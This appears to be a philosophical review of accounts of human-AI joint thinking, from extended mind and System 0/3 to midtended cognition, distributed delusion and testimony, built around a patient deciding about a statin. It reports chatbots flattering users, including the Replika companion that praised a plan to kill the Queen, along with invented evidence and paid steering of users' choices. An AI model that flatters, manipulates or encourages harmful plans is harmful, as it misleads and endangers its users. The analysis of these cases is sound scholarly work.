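If the chatbot is part of the user's mind, an altered note should affect the user more like a distorted memory than like an adviser's mistake. The experiments in which researchers secretly added items to people's stored lists suggest this, since participants often remembered the items as their own. Repeating the experiment with newly written advice would be a harder test of the idea, because people may well remember that the advice came from a chatbot.

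Even a clear result would leave some room for argument, because researchers have to decide what "the whole" is before they can change it. If they choose the decision that the patient and the chatbot reach together, the chatbot is a part by definition. If they choose the patient's own reasoning, they have to say in advance what makes reasoning hers.

### Can a part of the mind mislead its owner?

Biological memory often misleads people. They remember conversations that never happened and often don't notice the mistake. In "The Extended Mind", Twin Otto's notebook has the wrong street for a museum, but the entry still counts as his belief. So being wrong, even often and undetectably, can't disqualify a chatbot from being part of the user's mind unless it also disqualifies biological memory.

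Deliberate falsehood isn't obviously different. If a hypnotist convinced Inga that the museum was on 51st Street, the false belief would be hers. The hypnotist would have wronged her by altering her mind, which makes sense only if the implanted belief is part of it.

Suppose instead that a salesman could choose, every day, which of Inga's memories came to her when she went shopping. The memories would still be hers, but it would be strange to call the salesman's choices part of her remembering. The hypnotist made a change that then went on working for Inga, while the salesman keeps steering her for his own benefit. A chatbot that selects evidence to sell a supplement is like the salesman, and is a clear case of hostile scaffolding.

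Memory and chatbots also differ in how their errors get corrected. When Inga's memory sends her to the wrong street, she suffers the consequences and her brain can learn from them. The patient also suffers the consequences when a chatbot misleads her, but the company adjusts the model according to what it measures, which may be her approval or how often she returns rather than how well she decides. This is a difference of degree, since memory is also biased, often in its owner's favor, but it is still a principled reason to treat a chatbot's errors differently.

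### The patient's allergy and the patient's decision

A year later, a doctor asks the patient whether she has ever reacted badly to a drug. She opens the chatbot and reads out the name of the antibiotic from its note. She told the chatbot about the rash herself, always has the chatbot with her, and doesn't question the note. If Otto knows where the museum is, she knows which antibiotic to avoid, and an update that deleted the note would take away something she knew. The argument that she knows this would be weaker if the chatbot had written the note from a passing remark and she had never read it.

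The decision about the statin is different. When the patient's husband asks why she isn't taking it, she says the chatbot recommends trying a diet first. Inga would not say that her memory recommends 53rd Street. The patient mentions the chatbot because her trust in it is conditional, and she would change her mind if her pharmacist disagreed. Explaining her behaviour requires mentioning the chatbot, whereas mentioning the notebook added nothing to the explanation of Otto's. By Clark and Chalmers' own standard of simplicity, the chatbot is a source she consulted rather than part of her mind.

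Now suppose she gradually stops asking anyone else, follows each recommendation and no longer remembers which of her opinions came from the chatbot. Mentioning the chatbot would then add little to an explanation of what she does, and the case for calling it part of her decision-making would be much stronger. She would also be least likely to catch a mistake at this point. Cassinadri and Bianchini can accept this, since they don't think extension has to be good for the person.

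Both kinds of content can also appear in one reply. The chatbot might remind her which antibiotic to avoid and, in the next sentence, recommend a supplement in the same tone. She has good reason to accept the reminder without checking it, because it repeats what she once told the chatbot, but that reason doesn't apply to the recommendation.

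## How should a person and an AI thinking together be described?

If the chatbot's advice about the statin isn't part of the patient's mind, the plainest description is that she asked a source, got an answer and believed it. People do the same with doctors, pharmacists and neighbours. According to several recent accounts, this description misses something about generative AI. Those accounts are worth adopting only if they explain something that the plain description doesn't.

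### An added system of thought

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for AI, which they define as external to the brain, automated, data-driven, and dynamic, responding to the user in real time. Much of their theory describes routes from a question to an answer. If the patient has the chatbot find trials and then compares them herself, she is offloading part of her reasoning. If she has a brief hunch, asks the chatbot whether to take the drug, and adopts its answer, she has surrendered. On the "autopilot" route, she does no thinking of her own. Other routes are mixed, such as checking an answer before adopting it, and over time the AI's answers may retrain her intuitions. Shaw and Nave don't consider surrender irrational in itself, since deferring to a statistically better system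 can be the best policy.

Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, put AI at the start of the process. They chose the name System 0 because they see AI as a layer underneath the other two systems, preparing the information that both of them work on. (The labels can confuse, because *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) uses "System 0" for bodily processes and "System 3" for collective intelligence.)

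*Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea with the example of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Suppose the patient types "statins" into a search engine before she has decided what she wants to know. The summary mentions muscle pain first, and her news feed, which ranks stories by what she has clicked on before, has shown her two articles about it that week. She may then reason carefully about muscle pain and never ask about her risk of a heart attack. Ganapini and colleagues call this the *automation of relevance judgment*, meaning that software has selected what to bring to her attention before she has a question.

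They argue that System 3, by contrast, is only a new name for deference. A patient who accepts her doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning also adopts someone else's judgment as her own. They expect people would behave much the same way if a confident human adviser gave them the chatbot's answers.

In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people sided with GPT-5 more often than with a human adviser who had the same instructions. This is some evidence that it matters whether advice comes from an AI or a person. But a difference in trust doesn't require a third system of thought. A patient can trust cardiologists more than her neighbours without needing a separate system of thought for cardiologists.

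Distinguishing the routes is still useful, because "she took advice" describes both a patient who compared the trials and one who copied a conclusion. But people can take the same routes with a pharmacist. We also can't tell from their answers which route they took, since people often reach the same wrong answer on their own.

Ganapini and colleagues also object that nobody can surrender to a part of their own mind, so an AI that people surrender to can't be one of the mind's systems. The disagreement is partly about the word "system", since Shaw and Nave place System 3 outside the brain and describe it as part of a "cognitive ecology". Another objection is that Shaw and Nave's theory covers only deliberate consultation of AI. This fits their experiments better than their theory, because their diagram allows AI to process something before the person has begun to think about it.

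### Does System 0 explain more?

System 0 covers a case that advice-taking leaves out, where a feed or a summary steers people who haven't asked for advice. Newspaper editors have always steered readers this way. Ganapini and colleagues reply that a newspaper openly gives all its readers the same pages, whereas AI adapts to each person and blends into what she is doing. That difference is real, but it may be one of degree. A husband who reads the health news first and passes on what he thinks will interest his wife is also selecting for one reader, and she may not notice. If a difference in degree isn't enough to justify System 3, it isn't enough to justify System 0 either.

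There is only weak evidence for the stronger claim that this layer becomes part of the person's mind. Ganapini and colleagues cite Vicente and Matute (2023), whose participants used a biased AI on a simulated medical task and kept making its errors when they no longer had it. They take this as evidence that the AI had changed how people think from the inside. But a student taught a wrong rule also keeps applying it after the teacher leaves, even though the teacher was never part of the student's mind. Ganapini and colleagues also say that surrender, as Shaw and Nave describe it, should end with the consultation, but Shaw and Nave allow for lasting changes in intuition.

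Ganapini and colleagues also cite the "AI Ghostwriter Effect" as a sign that the AI's output had merged with users' thinking, but it seems to count against their view. Draxler and colleagues (2024) found that people did not feel they owned text an AI had written, but still declared themselves its authors. If the output had merged with their thinking, one would expect them to feel that the text was theirs. Claiming authorship without that feeling looks more like what politicians do with speeches that somebody else wrote.

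Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that interacting with a biased AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. Ganapini and colleagues cite this result and suggest that it points to a different mechanism. It may, but people could also have trusted the AI more or found its signals more consistent.

Their most original idea is *cognitive colonization*. It occurs when four things are true of an AI system:

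- The person relies on it so habitually that she takes its results as her own judgments.
- Someone else has set the goals that shape its output.
- She can't see those goals when she uses it.
- She would reject its influence if she reflected on it.

Suppose a company tunes a feed to keep people reading, and it shows the patient one alarming story about statins after another until she feels that the drugs are dangerous. She doesn't remember anyone telling her this, so she has no adviser to distrust. This is close to hostile scaffolding, except that scaffolding can stay outside the person.

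Ganapini and colleagues explain how something can be part of her and still foreign to her by comparing it to a naturalised citizen, who is fully a citizen but arrived by a different route. They say an unconscious prejudice can also work against a person's considered aims, but it grew with her, whereas a company set the feed's goals. They present colonization as a theoretical idea, not a condition that anyone has yet isolated. The idea keeps much of its practical value even if the feed is not part of her mind, because in either case she needs information that the feed didn't choose.

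Thinkframes, a rival proposal by Branda, treats AI as part of the surroundings that many people share. It is suited to describing whole populations, such as the millions of patients who read similar summaries and may all come to worry about the same side effect. Ganapini and colleagues consider this too coarse to capture how AI adapts to each person, but a health authority might well find it the more useful description.

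### Suggestions that arrive while an intention is forming

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) begins with a conversation at a conference. Someone wants to say what is wrong with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing but can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker takes it and finishes the sentence. The speaker already held the opinion, in a way, but the colleague helped give it a definite form.

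They call this kind of process *midtended*, because it lies between an intention that comes from within and one that extends into outside things. Their definition involves a person, a system that generates material, and a product such as a text. Midtention occurs when

- the system's contributions become part of how the person intentionally makes the product, and
- the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it.

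A person and an AI system working on the same text are thinking together only if the person adopts what the system adds as part of what she is trying to do.

They explain why this needs a new category by comparing it to pottery. A pot's shape emerges as the clay gives way to the potter's hands or resists them, but only the potter is trying to make a pot. With generative AI, they write, it is as if the clay had begun to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements, drawing on the history of pottery and on the potter's own earlier work. Most theories of extended cognition assume that only the person generates anything. On that assumption, the less a user notices a tool, the more directly it carries out her intentions. A smart racket that corrects a player's swing breaks this link, because it can feel natural while changing what the player does.

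They don't think theories of social thinking fit either. People who reason together are independent agents who can negotiate with each other. In their view, current AI systems lack that independence. The systems produce text with a purposeful structure, learned from human writing, without having purposes of their own.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo rank interactions by *depth*, or how finely the two contributions interweave. Midtention happens at the level of words and movements. Most of the patient's exchanges with her chatbot consist of whole questions and answers, so they are conversation rather than midtention, however much they influence her. Midtention could occur if she wrote to her doctor in an email program that completes sentences. Suppose she feels reluctant to start a statin without quite knowing why. She types "I'd rather not start the statin because", the program offers "I'm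 worried about side effects", and she accepts the suggestion, so side effects become her reason.

Their other dimension, *width*, is how much context the system uses. A narrow system uses only the last word or sentence, while a wide one might use everything she has ever written, including a complaint about sore legs after an earlier drug. The wide system's suggestion would be more likely to match what she would have said.

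In the email example, the suggestion that the patient accepted in half a second helped settle what she meant, and she may never have considered whether to trust it. Advice usually answers a question that someone already has, so midtention describes this case better than advice-taking does. Midtention also occurs between people, as in the example of the colleague at the conference, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo mention jazz musicians improvising together.

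The condition about authorship is the weak point. People might adopt a suggestion because it was what they were about to say, but also, as Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge, out of laziness or a fear that their own words would be worse. A sense of authorship doesn't distinguish these cases. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner, unsure which wine to order, whose AI glasses suggest one that suits both the fish and the diner's taste. The wine's producer has paid for the recommendation. The diner might have picked that wine anyway, or just as easily one of two others on the list. They warn of an "intention economy", in which companies pay to influence what people want while they are still deciding. A supplement company could likewise pay to influence how the AI completes the patient's sentence.

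### A tool that also agrees

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had been talking to "Sarai", a companion on the chatbot app Replika, whom he treated as his girlfriend. Osler recounts that when Chail told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he shared his plan, it called the plan "very wise". When he considered acting sooner, it said the plan was still viable. He asked whether it still loved him, knowing he was an assassin, and it said yes. Doctors judged that Chail had psychosis, with delusions and auditory hallucinations, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

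Osler argues that the delusion was spread across Chail and his chatbot, Sarai. Sarai ranked high on the features Osler uses to judge how distributed thinking is. It was always on his phone, it responded to him personally, and he relied on what it told him. It also did some of the work of developing and assessing the plan, as a journal or a map might once have done.

Unlike a journal, Sarai could also say that it was impressed and confirm his beliefs as another person would, which is why Osler calls such a chatbot a *quasi-Other* as well as a tool. People use each other to check what is real. Someone who hears ringing may ask a partner whether they hear it too, and a yes suggests the noise isn't just in the listener's ears. The chatbot seems to provide this kind of confirmation without any access to what it is confirming. When Osler told Claude that a mother was hiding a huge inheritance in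 a Swiss vault, Claude took the story as true and suggested what to do about it.

Osler distinguishes this from cases in which the AI supplies the error. Suppose Otto, the man with the notebook, switches to a chatbot that stores his favourite places in New York. The chatbot adds a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that doesn't exist, perhaps with a generated photograph of Otto standing in it. He may then seem to remember visiting it. For Osler, the mistake lies in the whole process of remembering, which now includes the chatbot, and not only in the chatbot's sentence.

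A simpler view of the Windsor case is that Chail was deluded and the chatbot, Sarai, encouraged him. Only Chail held the belief in the ordinary sense. He felt its importance, planned around it and risked his life for it, while the same software was presumably agreeing with other users about different things. The simpler view can also explain everything Sarai did, which was to flatter him, help with his plan and make him surer of himself. A human accomplice might have done the same, and no one would conclude that the accomplice contained part of his delusion.

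Osler's description works better as an account of how a delusion develops. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, user and chatbot seem to influence each other, and researchers who study only the user's beliefs, or only the accuracy of single replies, would miss this. That is a reason to study the exchange as a whole, but it doesn't show that the exchange itself holds a false belief. Osler allows for this reading and says that the mutual influence matters even to readers who reject distributed cognition.

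Osler also speculates that Sarai may have helped turn Chail's belief into action. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions, and a delusion that somebody else seems to share may feel more real. One case can't show that Sarai had this effect, since nobody knows what Chail would have done without the app.

The idea that a chatbot persuades by seeming like a person is easier to test, and the evidence is mixed. If the patient's chatbot tells her she is right to trust her own body, Osler would expect its agreement to have more effect because it seems to come from a person. But Cheng and colleagues found that a human-like style had no significant effect on people reading about quarrels, which fits ordinary advice-taking better. Those people had no relationship with the chatbot, though. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations ran longer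 once romance came up. Seeming like a person may therefore matter mostly because it keeps people talking.

### What is the patient talking to?

Calling the chatbot a source or a partner assumes that there is something there to be one. Chalmers addresses this in a talk, announced as the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and in a paper that Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes at length. Chalmers considers four candidates:

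- **The model.** It consists of numbers, which do nothing until a computer runs them.
- **The computer.** One machine serves many users, and a single conversation can move between machines.
- **A virtual copy of the model**, which several machines run in turn. The company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
- **The thread.** This is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the history of the conversation from the one before.

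Chalmers favours the view that the AI a person talks to is the thread, meaning a single conversation. If he is right, the patient talks to something new whenever she opens a new conversation, even if it has the same name and manner. When she says "But you told me on Monday that diet was enough", she may be addressing something that never told her anything. Stored notes complicate this because they carry over a few facts but not the whole history.

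Chalmers says that such a thread has *quasi-beliefs*, which means only that its behaviour makes sense if one interprets it as believing things. He chose the term to leave open whether it has real beliefs. By this standard the chatbot can quasi-believe that statins lower cholesterol, but Chalmers notes that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can quasi-believe that a flat has a certain shape. Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, so they may be closer to predictions about what a character would say.

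According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that the companion a user talks to is a character, like Frodo Baggins, with no persisting entity behind it. The post argues that this follows only if an interlocutor must have a continuing physical basis, and that other theories of identity don't require one.

### Source, shared memory or partner

Philosophers call it *testimony* when a speaker tells someone something so that they can believe it on the speaker's word. On one common view, the speaker vouches for what she says. If the pharmacist wrongly tells the patient that a statin is safe with her other medication, the patient can blame the pharmacist, who has a licence and a reputation to lose.

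Current chatbots don't meet this condition. The thread ends with the conversation, and no one can hold the chatbot to what it said. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning at all, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have. If this is right, the patient is reading text that only resembles testimony.

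She could still learn from the chatbot. A thermometer has no intentions either, and a reading of 39°C is a good reason to think she has a fever. Her trust should depend on how reliable the chatbot is on questions like hers, which she can't determine by judging its sincerity. A pharmacist would be accountable to her, but here the accountability has to come from the company, which chooses the training and can be taken to court, but also tells users to verify important information themselves.

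Psychologists call a couple who remember their holidays together a *transactive memory* system, in which each person stores part of what they need and knows roughly what the other remembers. The patient's chatbot partly fits this description, because she no longer memorises the name of the antibiotic now that she knows where to find it. But her husband was there when the rash appeared, so he can correct her if she names the wrong drug. The chatbot has only what she typed, so it can preserve her mistake. Two people with the same false memory can also make each other more certain of it, as Osler points out, but each had a separate chance to remember correctly.

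Besides remembering, a *thought partner* should understand what the other person is trying to work out, share that goal, and object when that person makes a mistake. Some systems do the work of a partner very well, as Tao's use of a chatbot on the Jacobian counterexample shows.

Whether AI systems share the user's goal is harder to settle. Using Chalmers's terms, one can ask whether a chatbot quasi-desires what a patient wants without deciding whether it wants anything. The best evidence would be how it behaves when helping her reach her goal might displease her. Suppose she has said that she wants to avoid a heart attack but is tired of hearing about statins. A partner in her decision would raise the drug once more if a new test result made it important, whereas a chatbot that mainly seeks approval would drop the subject. Sycophancy is evidence against calling a system a partner, even if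 the system has excellent medical knowledge.

### Belief, credit and blame

The accounts imply different things about what the patient ends up believing and who deserves the credit or blame. Many of the entries below are inferences, because the researchers who hold these views don't address every point.

| Account | Who holds the resulting belief? | Who gets credit for a new idea? | Who answers for an error? | What would favour it? |
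|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or testimony | The user, once she accepts it | Whoever produced it | The adviser, or the company if the adviser is an AI, and the user if she trusted it carelessly | People treat an AI like an equally trusted human |
| System 3 | The user, who adopts the AI's answer | Depends on the route she took | The user for surrendering, and the company for the answer | People reason less for themselves with an AI than with an equally trusted human |
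| System 0 | The user, whose mind includes the AI | Partly the user, even for what the AI selected | Mainly whoever set the hidden goals | People treat what the AI selected as their own judgment, even after learning about the selection |
| Midtended cognition | The user | The user as author, with a contribution from the AI | The user for what she endorsed, and any company that steered it | A suggestion changes people's reasons more in mid-sentence than before they start |
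| Distributed delusion | The user and the AI together | Both, for what emerged between them | Left open | The exchange predicts the belief better than the user and the replies do separately |
| Thought partner | Each may hold it | Both | Both, if the AI could be accountable | The AI pursues the shared goal at the cost of approval |

A history of the Jacobian counterexample can credit each contributor without deciding whether the model was a tool, a partner or part of Alpöge's mind. Mathew prompted the question, Claude Fable 5 did work that led to the map, Alpöge announced it, and Tao explained much of why it works. Being an author also means answering for the result, which a person can do and the model can't. Contributions to midtended writing are harder to list because they may be single words. A program could record that the patient accepted "I'm worried about side effects", but not whether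 she would have written it anyway.

Blame depends on who had control, what they could have foreseen and what duties they had, not on where the thinking happened. The court sentenced Chail, and it could have done so even if it had accepted that his delusion was partly in the chatbot. A company can be at fault for a product that praises a plan to kill someone, even though the company never held the belief behind it. If the patient refuses the statin because of an invented trial, her doctor may be blameless, but a developer that knew its model often invented trials may be at fault.

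The accounts conflict mainly over where the mind ends. Ganapini and colleagues put the AI inside it, Shaw and Nave put the AI outside it, and Osler treats the thinking as spread across the person and the AI. These can't all be right about the same AI reply. But the accounts also describe different moments, so several could be true of the same patient. A feed can direct her attention before she has a question, an email program can supply her with a reason while she writes, and a chatbot can give her a verdict and then agree with her for a week.

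An experiment could test whether these moments differ. Suppose four groups of volunteers encounter the same exaggerated claim about muscle pain. One group sees it in a personalised feed, another accepts it as a suggested ending to a sentence they are writing, a third gets it as a chatbot's answer, and a fourth hears it from an equally trusted human adviser. Two weeks later, the researchers ask the volunteers what they believe and where they got it from, then reveal that the claim came from a supplement seller.

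If thinking with an AI is just advice-taking, the four groups should give up the claim about equally often. If System 0 and midtention describe something beyond advice-taking, people in the first two groups should more often think the worry was their own, and keep it. The study includes a human adviser because people sometimes keep believing a claim after learning that its source was bad, no matter who told them the claim. If the volunteers who asked the chatbot respond like those who spoke to the adviser, there is little reason to add a System 3.
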